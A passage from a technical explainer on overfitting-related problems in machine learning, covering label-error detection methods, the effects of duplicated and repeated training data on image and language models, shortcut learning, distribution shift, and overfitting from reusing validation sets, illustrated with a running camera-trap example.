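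If a network is nearly certain of a class other than the label, the entropy is close to zero, so the formula gives the example a less suspicious score than one with an uncertain prediction. The method works only because predictions for mislabelled images stayed uncertain in the data that Li and colleagues examined. A correctly labelled one-off example that the network learns only at the very end would still look mislabelled for most of training.

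### A benchmark of detection methods

In a 2025 benchmark, Pickler and colleagues measured the false negative rate, the share of wrong labels missed, of 25 detection methods in 17 settings, with image and tabular data and both artificial and real label errors. Each method ranked the training examples by suspicion and flagged as many as there were wrong labels. It therefore flagged one correct label for every wrong one it missed, so a false negative rate of 20% also means that 20% of the flagged labels are correct.

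The most reliable method was a new combination that Pickler and colleagues call MeanProb-LM. It averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then takes the margin between their logarithms:

$$S_i=\max_{k\ne\tilde y_i}\ln\bar p_{i,k}-\ln\bar p_{i,\tilde y_i}.$$

If a photograph labelled "fox" has an average probability of 0.3 for "fox" and 0.6 for "domestic cat", its score is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. A positive score means another class had a higher average probability than the labelled one. The table gives false negative rates in per cent, with the share of wrong labels in each dataset in brackets.

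| Method | CIFAR-10, symmetric (20%) | CIFAR-100, pair-flip (20%) | CIFAR-10N (9%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at last epoch | 9.0 | 49.3 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Average loss | 7.5 | 47.1 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Average margin | 7.1 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| MeanProb-LM | 7.2 | 17.7 | 23.4 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Epoch of first agreement with the label | 19.2 | 25.8 | 47.1 | 44.9 | 42.8 |
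| Confident learning (one variant) | 15.0 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 60.1 |

The last three datasets contain real annotation errors. CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 with labels from crowd workers, and the other two are collections of clothing and food images. Confident learning estimates how often each class is mistaken for every other class, using a separate probability threshold for each.

Averaging over epochs helps because single predictions fluctuate, and because a network may have memorised the wrong labels by the last epoch. The margin helps most with pair-flip noise, where all the confusion is between the true class and one other. A version of MeanProb-LM based on loss instead of margin did better on Food-101N, at 33.1%, and a clustering method did better on a set of heart-rate records, missing 21% of the errors compared with 31% for MeanProb-LM. But MeanProb-LM was never far behind on the image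 datasets, which makes it useful when you don't know what kind of errors to expect.

Symmetric noise makes the task look much easier than it is. Even the best methods missed about a quarter to a third of the real errors in the table.

Pickler and colleagues also tested cross-validation, which scores each example with a network that hasn't trained on it, and found no consistent benefit. It improved three of the four variants of confident learning in most settings, but it usually made the two margin scores they tried worse, perhaps because each network has less data. Feldman defines a memorised label as one that a network predicts only if the example was in its training set. Cross-validation leaves the example out, so it is almost bound to flag a one-off example whose correct label has to be memorised.

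The benchmark doesn't report separate results for rare or difficult examples, and this omission matters more than the differences between the leading methods. With 9% wrong labels and a false negative rate of 23.4%, MeanProb-LM flags about 2.3% of the correct labels in CIFAR-10N. Deleting these correctly labeled examples would do little harm if they were spread evenly over the data, but it could remove whole subgroups if they were concentrated among rare examples.

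### Second-split forgetting

A different approach is to see how a network forgets an example once it stops training on it. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Split the training set at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it fits every label.
3. Continue training the same network on B only, with the same settings.
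4. After each epoch on B, record its predictions for the examples in A.

Second-split forgetting time is measured by training a network on one half of the data, A, and then continuing training on only the other half, B. For an example in A, it is the first epoch of training on B after which the network never again predicts the example's recorded label. A short time suggests the label may be wrong. Repeating the procedure with the halves swapped gives times for the examples in B.

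Suppose A contains a typical deer labelled "fox". B contains about 2,500 deer, nearly all correctly labelled, and training on them pushes the network back towards "deer" for this photograph too. B has nothing similar to the black fox, so training on B doesn't directly push the network away from its label, and the network forgets that label only gradually, as its weights drift.

Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many more features than examples. There is a time during training on B at which, with high probability, the model has forgotten the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. With unlimited training on B, it forgets both. It then predicts the true class for the mislabelled example, but does no better than chance on the rare one. The proof assumes that B contains no wrong labels or rare examples, and that the typical features of different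 subgroups are at right angles to each other.

In the main experiments, 10% of the labels in each half were wrong. The next table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
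| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs with a prediction matching the label | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Average probability of the recorded label | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

The case for second-split forgetting as a detector of wrong labels is weaker than Maini and colleagues' summary suggests. They summarise the CIFAR-10 result as 0.94 for second-split forgetting, against 0.58 to 0.90 for scores from the first half of training, but the average probability of the recorded label reached 0.947. On CIFAR-100, a simple count of matching predictions also did better than second-split forgetting. Combining second-split forgetting with learning time did best on all three datasets, which suggests that the two contain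 different information.

Maini and colleagues removed suspicious examples from CIFAR-10 and retrained the network. With noisy labels, removing the examples that the network forgot first improved test accuracy. Removing those it learned last was little better than removing examples at random, and became much worse than random as they removed more. Late-learned examples must therefore include many useful ones, as Feldman's theory predicts.

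To test rare subgroups directly, they grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, such as "trees", with five subgroups each. They kept 500 images of one subgroup and roughly 250, 125, 62 and 31 of the others, and repeated the experiment 20 times, varying which subgroups were rare. Subgroup size strongly affected learning time but barely affected forgetting time. A method that flags quickly forgotten examples should therefore be less likely to pick out rare ones. However, this is a much easier case than the black fox, because even the smallest subgroup had about 15 images in each half, so B contained similar images.

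The method failed when Maini and colleagues put the wrong labels in the rare subgroups of an artificial dataset. The network then forgot the wrong labels about as slowly as the rare correct ones, and mostly kept predicting them to the end of the run. B had too few examples of those subgroups to contradict the wrong labels. In the wardens' case, if the black animal is really a cat and the only one of its kind, slow forgetting would wrongly suggest that its label is correct.

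A network can also forget correctly labelled examples quickly. When a network had to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first examples it forgot included horses against the sky and aeroplanes on green backgrounds. It had learned from the rest of the data to associate blue backgrounds with aeroplanes. The same could happen to the wardens' wildcats. They share most of their features with domestic cats, so they aren't the independent subgroup that the theory assumes, and training on the roughly 425 domestic cats in B would push the network towards classifying the wildcats as domestic.

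The learning rate for the second half also matters. If it is very low, the network fits B without forgetting much of A, and if it is too high, the network forgets nearly everything. Rates similar to those in the first half worked well in most experiments, although Maini and colleagues used a rate ten times lower on CIFAR-100. With a suitable rate, forgetting times agreed better between repeated runs than learning times did (a correlation of about 0.8, against 0.5). Forgetting times also remained useful with the Adam optimiser, which made the network learn many wrong labels as early as correct ones.

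When the training set has only one example of its kind, evidence about whether its label is right has to come from elsewhere. An expert can look at the photograph, or the wardens can try to photograph the animal again. A second copy of the same file wouldn't help, because it would repeat the label whether or not it was right. If the wardens already have correctly labelled validation photographs of black foxes, they can train networks with and without the doubtful example and compare the results on those photographs. Usynin and colleagues call the effect of one example on another "cross-influence", and measuring it can separate a useful rare example from a useless or mislabelled one when measuring memorisation alone can't.

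## What duplicated records do

Extra copies of a photograph in the training set give it more weight in the loss without adding new information. They also give the network more chances to memorise it, which can use capacity that would otherwise help with other photographs. If the test set also contains copies of training photographs, memorising them lowers the test error and hides overfitting.

### Extra weight for the same evidence

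If a training set has $K$ distinct records and record $j$ appears $m_j$ times, the average training loss is

$$\hat L(f)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j\,\ell_j(f),\qquad w_j=\frac{m_j}{\sum_k m_k}.$$

Copying a record is therefore the same as giving it a larger weight. The 400 frames of the sleeping fox together have 15% of the total weight given to fox photographs, while each of the other 2,200 has about 0.04%.

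The effective number of records, $K_{\text{eff}}=1/\sum_j w_j^2$, is one way to summarise uneven weights. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* for documents that share a meaning. $K_{\text{eff}}$ equals $K$ if every record appears equally often. For the foxes it is only about 42 if the 400 frames are identical, so the average loss on foxes varies with the choice of photographs as much as it would with about 42 independent photographs. Deleting 399 of the frames would raise $K_{\text{eff}}$ to 2,201.

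The figure of 42 exaggerates the harm to a large network. Once the network fits the frames of the sleeping fox, their loss is near zero and they hardly affect the gradient, so the rest of training depends mostly on the other 2,200 photographs. As with class weights, the extra weight matters most early in training, or in a network too small to fit everything.

### Copies in both the training and test sets

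Suppose the camera took 480 frames of the sleeping fox. A random split puts about 400 of them in the training set and 40 each in the validation and test sets. If the network has a recall of 75% on the other 220 test foxes and gets all 40 copies right, its measured recall rises to $(165+40)/260$, or 79%, although the network has not improved. The wardens can avoid this by putting all the frames from a burst in the same set.

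The same thing happens in CIFAR-100, where Barz and Denzler found that 891 of the 10,000 test images have a copy in the training set. (The 10% given earlier also includes copies within the test set.) A network called ResNet-110 had an error of 2.9% on those 891 images and 26.1% on the whole test set. Its error $e$ on the other images follows from

$$0.261=0.0891\times0.029+0.9109\,e,$$

which gives about 28.4%. When Barz and Denzler replaced the copies with new images, the measured error was 29.2%, slightly more than this, so the replacements may have been harder than the average test image. Their worry was that copies favour networks with more capacity for memorising. But the replacement didn't change the ranking of the six networks on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two nearly equal networks changed places.

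Memorisation doesn't explain all of the low error on copies. *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images in Fashion-MNIST because they nearly duplicated training images. The accuracy of a simple linear classifier then fell from 82.9% to 82.0%, so it had classified about 97% of the removed images correctly. A linear classifier can hardly memorise individual images among 60,000, so the removed images were probably easy to classify anyway. For example, a plain T-shirt is easy to recognise and likely to have a near-duplicate.

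### Repeating a tenth of a corpus

Duplicates within the training set can also worsen predictions on entirely new data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens appeared once and the other 10% came from a small set of repeated texts. An intermediate number of repeats did a lot of damage, while a few repeats or a very large number did little. With 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly on new text as one with 340 million.

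They suggest a simple reason why memorising can pay. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token and a model half its size about 2.2, while perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. If memorising the repeated tenth costs the model half its effective size, the average training loss is

$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98,$$

which is still lower than 2.0. Training therefore favours memorisation even though new text suffers. If the repeated set is large and each text appears only twice, the model can't memorise it. If the set is tiny, memorising it takes little capacity. The damage should peak in between, and in the experiments it did so roughly where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

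Repeated data also hurt copying more than overall performance. When it made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful repeat count, some models copied a passage from their input only as well as a model a third of their size, while their overall loss matched that of a model at most 15% smaller. Hernandez and colleagues connect this to weaker "induction heads", parts of the network that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

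All these models trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead scaled the training text with the model. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages that others had already deduplicated. The standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and others used from a quarter of that to four times that. Again, 10% of the tokens came from repeated documents. Within each group of runs, they varied only the number of repeats, adjusting the size of the repeated pool to keep the total constant. They tested the models on about 150 million tokens of separate text.

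The largest model was trained on 6.88 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and 688 million of those came from repeated data. Those 688 million could be 68.8 million distinct tokens appearing ten times each, or 688,000 appearing a thousand times each. The damage was greatest when roughly 4.4 million tokens appeared about 155 times each.

Across all the groups, the highest test loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% above the loss without repetition. To express this as wasted computation, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the six standard runs without repetition:

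$$L(C)=2.365+6.647\times10^5\,C^{-0.317}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, about six per parameter per token. For the 344-million-parameter model, $C$ is about $1.42\times10^{19}$, and the curve gives a loss of 2.93. At the worst repeat count, the loss was about 3.01, which the curve gives for only 67% of that computation. The compute-equivalent loss is therefore 33%, although the loss itself rose by less than 3%, because the curve is so shallow at this point. If the copies had merely been useless, about a tenth of the computation would have been wasted, so most of the 33% must come from harm to what the model learned from the other text.

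The next table takes the peak from the fitted trend, which gives 150 repeats for the largest model instead of the 155 from its own runs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Worst repeat count | Distinct repeated tokens | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 1,360 | 0.05 million | 19% |
| 48 million | 0.96 billion | 980 | 0.10 million | 19% |
| 63 million | 1.26 billion | 750 | 0.17 million | 21% |
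| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 520 | 0.36 million | 21% |
| 153 million | 3.06 billion | 320 | 0.95 million | 26% |
| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 150 | 4.7 million | 33% |

The number of repeats that does the most harm falls roughly in inverse proportion to model size ($N^{-0.96}$) and hardly depends on the length of training. A larger model can memorise a larger pool of repeated text, so the most harmful combination for it is more text repeated fewer times. The harm from a given set of copies therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

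The trend shouldn't be extended far, because at about 60 billion parameters it would put the worst repeat count at one, which means no repetition. Its exponent also depends on how one counts parameters. Most of the smallest model's parameters are in the tables that translate between tokens and internal vectors. Without those tables, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest instead of ten times, and the exponent would be closer to −0.6. Chudnovsky and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they are more confident that the peak exists than they are in the exact percentages.

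### A linear model with the same peak

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the peak without a transformer, using linear regression in which the model can see only $m$ of the features that determine the answer. The hidden features act like an error in each training answer. Errors in different examples partly cancel, but every copy of one example has the same error, so the variance of the summed error grows in proportion to $r$ for $r$ separate examples and to $r^2$ for $r$ copies.

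Suppose $n$ examples appear once and $d$ others appear $r$ times each. Let $C_u$ and $C_d$ be the matrices $X^\top X$ of the visible features, for the single and the repeated examples respectively, counting each repeated example once. Let $G=C_u+rC_d$, which counts every copy, and $Q=C_u+r^2C_d$, which reflects the error that copies share. If the hidden part has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected test error is

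$$\sigma^2\left[1+\operatorname{tr}(G^{-2}Q)\right].$$

The 1 is unavoidable error, because the hidden features aren't among the model's inputs. The trace is the extra error from learning on a finite and partly repeated sample. The table gives approximate values for 100 visible features, 9,000 examples that appear once and 1,000 rows of repeated examples.

| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Extra test error, as a share of $\sigma^2$ |
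|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

A single example repeated 1,000 times distorts the model's weights badly, but in only one direction. A hundred examples repeated ten times each affect every direction, but the 9,000 other examples mostly outweigh them. Ten examples repeated 100 times each distort ten directions heavily, which causes more total distortion than either of the other cases.

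If there are far fewer repeated examples than features, the $B=rd$ repeated rows add approximately $Brm/(n+rm)^2$ to the error. This is largest at $r=n/m$, which is 90 copies here. A model with more features therefore peaks at fewer copies of a larger pool, as the language models did. But the regression explains why there is a peak much better than it explains where the peak is. If $m$ stands for parameters and $n$ for tokens, $n/m$ was the same in all six standard runs, so the worst repeat count should have stayed constant, but it fell ninefold.

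### Repeating the whole corpus

Training for several epochs repeats every record equally, so it doesn't favour any of them. In language modelling, the usual rule has been that training for about four epochs works almost as well as training on the same amount of new data. The rule comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which draws on about 400 trained models. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

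Their formula treats repeated text as a smaller amount of new text. With $U$ distinct tokens and $R$ passes after the first, the effective amount is

$$D'=U+UR^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right),\qquad R^*\approx15.$$

Under the formula, four epochs on the same text are equivalent to 3.7 epochs of new text, and sixteen are equivalent to 10.5. No number of passes is equivalent to more than 16. The formula never gives a higher loss for more passes, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs, for example with 44 epochs.

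Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as fully useful and then add a separate penalty for overfitting:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{\beta}}+P\,R^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

The first two terms don't depend on the number of epochs. The other two have opposite effects, as their fitted values show for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million distinct tokens.

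| Epochs | Too little training data | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Eight epochs is the best of these choices, even though overfitting has clearly begun. Doubling the model's size while keeping the same text multiplies the penalty by about 2.5. On the multi-epoch runs in the main experiment, the new formula explained 99% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the older one.

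Lovelace and colleagues also tested the new formula by using it to choose a model size and number of epochs. With 500 million distinct tokens and the same computation for each model, the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, while the older one gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The larger model had the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.7 against 19.3. A larger model overfits faster per epoch, but it uses up the computation in fewer epochs. Increasing the weight decay tenfold cut the overfitting coefficient in the simplest version of the formula by about 70%, but it raised the loss of models trained for one epoch.

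A further study explains why reports about repetition seemed to conflict. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with the same amount of new text and found that the cost depends mainly on

$$z=\frac{RN}{U},$$

the number of extra epochs divided by the distinct tokens per parameter. In Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch setting, $z$ is about 0.6 and the predicted cost is tiny. With one billion distinct tokens for every model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four on ordinary web pages. Four epochs is therefore a reasonable rule only for models with a similar amount of text per parameter.

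The order of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong split the text into parts and, in some runs, repeated each part many times before moving to the next. This made the loss on new text much higher than when the repeats were spread out. It also nearly closed the gap between the loss on new text and the loss on training text, presumably because the model had forgotten the earlier parts.

### Near-duplicates and model size

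Whether two different records act as duplicates depends partly on the model. Kazdan and colleagues altered 1,000 English web pages, for example by translating them into Chinese or capitalising every other letter, and compared the gradient from each page with the gradient from its altered version. In weaker models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English pages. In stronger models they were clearly more alike, so training on a translation would change the weights in much the same way as training on the original again.

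Let $\rho$ be this similarity, from 0 for unrelated gradients to 1 for identical ones. In Kazdan and colleagues' simplified theory, $n$ documents drawn at random from $K$ different meanings are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents. Four million documents with one million meanings are worth 2.9 million if $\rho=0.1$, but only 0.9 million if $\rho=0.9$. The same collection is effectively smaller for a model that recognises the shared meanings.

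The evidence that translated duplicates harm training is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues' models were too small to treat translations alike, so they used exact copies instead. Drawing the training text from a limited pool did little harm to the smallest models and much more to larger ones. But the larger models also trained on more text and repeated the pool more often, so the greater harm could come from the repetition, the models' size or both.

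Augmentation can have a similar effect in image training. Barz and Denzler point out that it reproduces many of the differences between near-duplicates, such as shifts in colour or position. For example, a network trained on randomly brightened photographs has in effect already seen a near-duplicate that is only a brighter copy of one of them.

### When repetition beat new data

Repetition can also help, at least in fine-tuning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on long worked solutions. In one comparison, every run had 51,200 updates, each on one solution. Some runs used many solutions once each, while others repeated a smaller set many times. The table gives average accuracy across two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

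| Epochs × solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17% | 8% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 37% | 29% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 39% | 23% |
| 128 × 400 | 38% | 12% |

Olmo3-7B's accuracy more than doubled while its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially. Qwen3-4B did best at eight epochs and lost most of the gain with further training. Gains levelled off once a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training at that point.

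Much of the improvement seems to come from the models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. They finished only 24% after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32. If those rates apply to the Olmo3-7B runs in the table, roughly 70% of finished answers were right after one epoch and 45% after 32. The one-epoch model probably finished mostly easy problems, so it didn't necessarily reason better, but the comparison gives little reason to think that repetition improved reasoning. New solutions also remained useful, since increasing their number from 400 to 1,600 in a separate 16-epoch experiment raised accuracy from 26% to 36%.

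Training on solutions with wrong final answers did no harm either. After 16 epochs on 400 of them, Olmo3-7B scored 29% on the science questions, compared with 23% after training on correct ones. But the final answer is a small part of a solution thousands of tokens long, and much of the rest may be sound. In a dataset like the wardens', the network learns to predict only the label.

### Repeated wrong labels

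A wrong label on a single photograph often stands out because similar photographs are labelled correctly. If a script labels all 400 frames of the sleeping fox "badger", the most similar photographs share the same wrong label. They push the weights in the same direction 400 times per epoch, so the network learns "badger" for this scene early. The frames then have low loss and a high margin, so their labels would appear clean in scores based on training dynamics.

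Leaving out one frame at a time doesn't reveal the memorisation. The network still learns the wrong label from the other 399, so Feldman's memorisation value is close to zero for each frame even though the network has memorised the scene. Five-fold cross-validation has the same weakness. When one copy of a photograph is held out, the chance that at least one other copy is in the training folds is 80% with two copies in total and 96% with three. Second-split forgetting also fails, because each half of the data contains about 200 of the frames. If the test set contains further copies, the wrong predictions on them count as correct.

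This argument is based on how the scores work, not on an experiment, but the linear regression supports part of it, since copies share the same error and averaging them doesn't reduce it. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, a vote among five independent labels reduced a 20% error rate to 5.8%, whereas a vote among five copies of one label would leave it at 20%.

The wardens should therefore group copies before looking for label errors, and hold out whole groups when they cross-validate. If volunteers labelled the frames separately, any disagreement within a group points to a mistake. If one label was copied to the whole group, they only need to check one frame per group.

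### Oversampling a rare class

Oversampling means deliberately duplicating examples of a rare class. If the wardens include each of their 50 wildcat photographs 100 times, they have as many wildcat records as deer records, but still only 50 different wildcat photographs. A third of the enlarged training set is then copies, and the effective number of records falls from 10,000 to about 440.

On average, oversampling changes the gradient in the same way as multiplying the loss on each wildcat by 100, but the mini-batches differ. With a weighted loss, about half the batches of 128 contain no wildcat, and the others contain perhaps one, with a weight of 100. With oversampling, practically every batch contains dozens, so the gradient varies less from batch to batch. However, the network now sees each wildcat 1,000 times in ten epochs, which gives it many chances to memorise the log behind the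 animal.

Milder oversampling may be a better compromise. Chai and Xiong compared two ways of repeating text, keeping the number of distinct tokens and the total the same. Repeating a smaller subset four times gave a slightly higher loss than repeating a larger one twice, but the difference was too small to suggest an ideal number of wildcat copies. Varying the copies can also help. When Chai and Xiong split repeated text into tokens differently each time, the loss fell considerably at 16 epochs but rose slightly at four or fewer. Random crops and lighting changes vary photographs in a similar way, though they can't show the network a new wildcat.

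Oversampling also repeats labelling mistakes. If most photographs labelled "wildcat" show other animals, as in the earlier example with 20% symmetric noise, oversampling mostly copies errors. The wardens should check those labels before oversampling.

They should also split the data before making any copies. If they copy each wildcat photograph 100 times and then split at random, almost every wildcat photograph in the validation set will have copies in the training set. A network that has memorised 50 photographs could then have a validation recall of nearly 100% and still miss wildcats in new photographs.

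## Other failures that look like overfitting

A network can do badly on new photographs even if every label is right, no species is rare and no photograph appears twice. Some of these failures produce a large generalisation gap, as overfitting does. Others produce almost no gap on the wardens' own data and show up only when somebody uses the network.

### Underfitting and failed optimisation

A network underfits when its training error stays well above that of the best possible predictor on the same labels. The baseline is that predictor's error rather than zero because, when some labels are wrong, even a network that names every animal correctly has some training error. A network that can't express the right rule has a high approximation error. One trained badly, for example with a learning rate (step size) far too large or too small, has a high optimisation error.

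A network's structure can limit what it can fit as much as its size does. Liu and Lu describe networks for modular addition that process both numbers with the same weights, so they have to give the same answer to 7 + 50 and 50 + 7. If random errors give these two sums different answers in the training set, the network can't fit both, however many hidden units it has. In a training set with half of all sums and 30% wrong answers, about half the sums also appear in reverse order, and 51% of those pairs have conflicting answers. The training error therefore can't fall below about 13% at any width.

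The small AlexNet in the random-label experiments is a case of failed optimisation. It failed to converge only when trained with weight decay, which doesn't change the number of weights, so its size wasn't the obstacle.

The wardens can tell the two causes apart by changing only the learning rate. If training error falls sharply, the problem was optimisation. If no learning rate helps but a wider network does, the original was probably too small, although wider networks can also be easier to train. A clearer sign of failed optimisation is a narrower version of the same network reaching a lower training error, because the wider one can express everything the narrower one can.

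A model trained with a poor learning rate can still reach a low training error. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The networks generalised only if the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude, yet training accuracy reached 100% with every optimisation method tested. A poor learning rate can therefore cause a real generalisation gap on clean data, and retuning it may be enough to close the gap.

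### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a model is trained and tested on data from one distribution, $D$, but used on data from another, $D'$. The harm is the increase in expected loss, $L_{D'}(f)-L_D(f)$. The ordinary generalisation gap doesn't include this increase, because the training and test data both come from $D$.

*Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia* reports a network that sorted chest X-rays into COVID-19 pneumonia, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. Its average AUC fell from 0.952 on held-out X-rays from the training source to 0.859 on X-rays from elsewhere. This means it scored an X-ray from outside a class above one from inside it in an average of 14.1% of pairs, up from 4.8%. The confidence intervals were far too narrow for chance to explain the drop, and five competing methods also did worse on the external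 data.

An overfitted network also does badly on held-out data from its own source, but this one did well there. The new images could just be harder, though. To check, one can train the same kind of network on the new source and test it on held-out images from that source. If it does well, the problem is the mismatch between the two sources.

The wardens' random split puts photographs from every camera in all three sets, so their test error is a poor estimate of the error on a camera in a new valley. They would get a better estimate by holding out all the photographs from a few cameras.

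### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. If 45 of the 50 training photographs of wildcats come from one camera with a fence post in view, a network could learn that a post means "wildcat". Most of the validation wildcats would have the post behind them too, so recall would be high and the gap between training and validation performance small. Recognising one wildcat photograph by a log that appears in no other is memorisation, which does increase the gap.

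The best test is to change only the cue. The wardens could edit the post out of the wildcat photographs and paste it into photographs of deer. If the network then predicts "wildcat" for the deer photographs and no longer does for the wildcat ones, it relies on the post.

A shift can occur without a shortcut, and vice versa, because a shift is a property of the data rather than of the rule the network has learned. A blurry lens can lower the accuracy of a network that uses no shortcut, and a shortcut does no visible harm as long as every new site has the same cue.

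### A hard case with both

The two occurred together in systems for detecting COVID-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way as several published systems. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the label. The networks did well on held-out images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays did well on held-out Spanish ones and badly on the original X-rays, so the Spanish images weren't simply harder.

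A shift in how the disease looks would explain this pattern just as well as a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. The gap was no smaller in two simpler models, so excess capacity was an unlikely cause. Because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, some positive patients may have had no visible signs of disease. But the gap persisted when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

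The most direct evidence came from the small markers that show which side of the body is which, because their style differed between the collections. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, each image's predicted odds of COVID-19 moved towards the class that usually had its new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

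This shows that the networks used the markers, but not how much of the performance loss the markers caused. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible but less certain than the marker result, since some of the loss could come from real signs of disease that look different in other hospitals.

Good results at a new hospital wouldn't have ruled out a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the new images too, so a shortcut based on those could still work there. In a case like this, one needs to test both on images from a new source and on images in which the cue has been edited.

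### Choosing too often on one validation set

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) defines adaptive overfitting as overfitting caused by reusing a test set. It measures this by the adaptivity gap, $L_D(f)-L_S(f)$, where $L_D$ is the loss on the data distribution and $L_S$ is the loss on the reused set. Reusing a validation set causes the same problem. It can happen even when the training data is perfect, because it comes from choosing between models by their scores on the reused set.

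Suppose the wardens compare 50 networks that all have a true accuracy of 82%. On 1,000 validation photographs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the networks' mistakes were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 2.7 points above its true accuracy on average. The gap is usually smaller because networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes.

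*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with a smaller test set. A pipeline chosen by comparing 50 candidates on 200 cases scored 92.0% on those cases, while one chosen without using them scored 86.0% on 200 untouched cases. By the same calculation, luck alone would add about 5.5 points. This was a single run, and the untouched score has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

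In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on real benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings for one type of network, then chose one setting by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. The table shows how much better the setting chosen by test accuracy did on the test set, averaged for each of eight types of network. The last three benchmarks are language tasks.

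| Benchmark | Examples available | Gain from choosing on the test set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.20–0.85 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 |
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.26–2.81 |

On 2,000 new images made to resemble CIFAR-10, the two choices did about equally well, so the gain on the original test images was luck. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every network on the test set, the ranking hardly changed. But random settings don't depend on earlier results, and someone who adjusts each attempt based on the last might overfit more.

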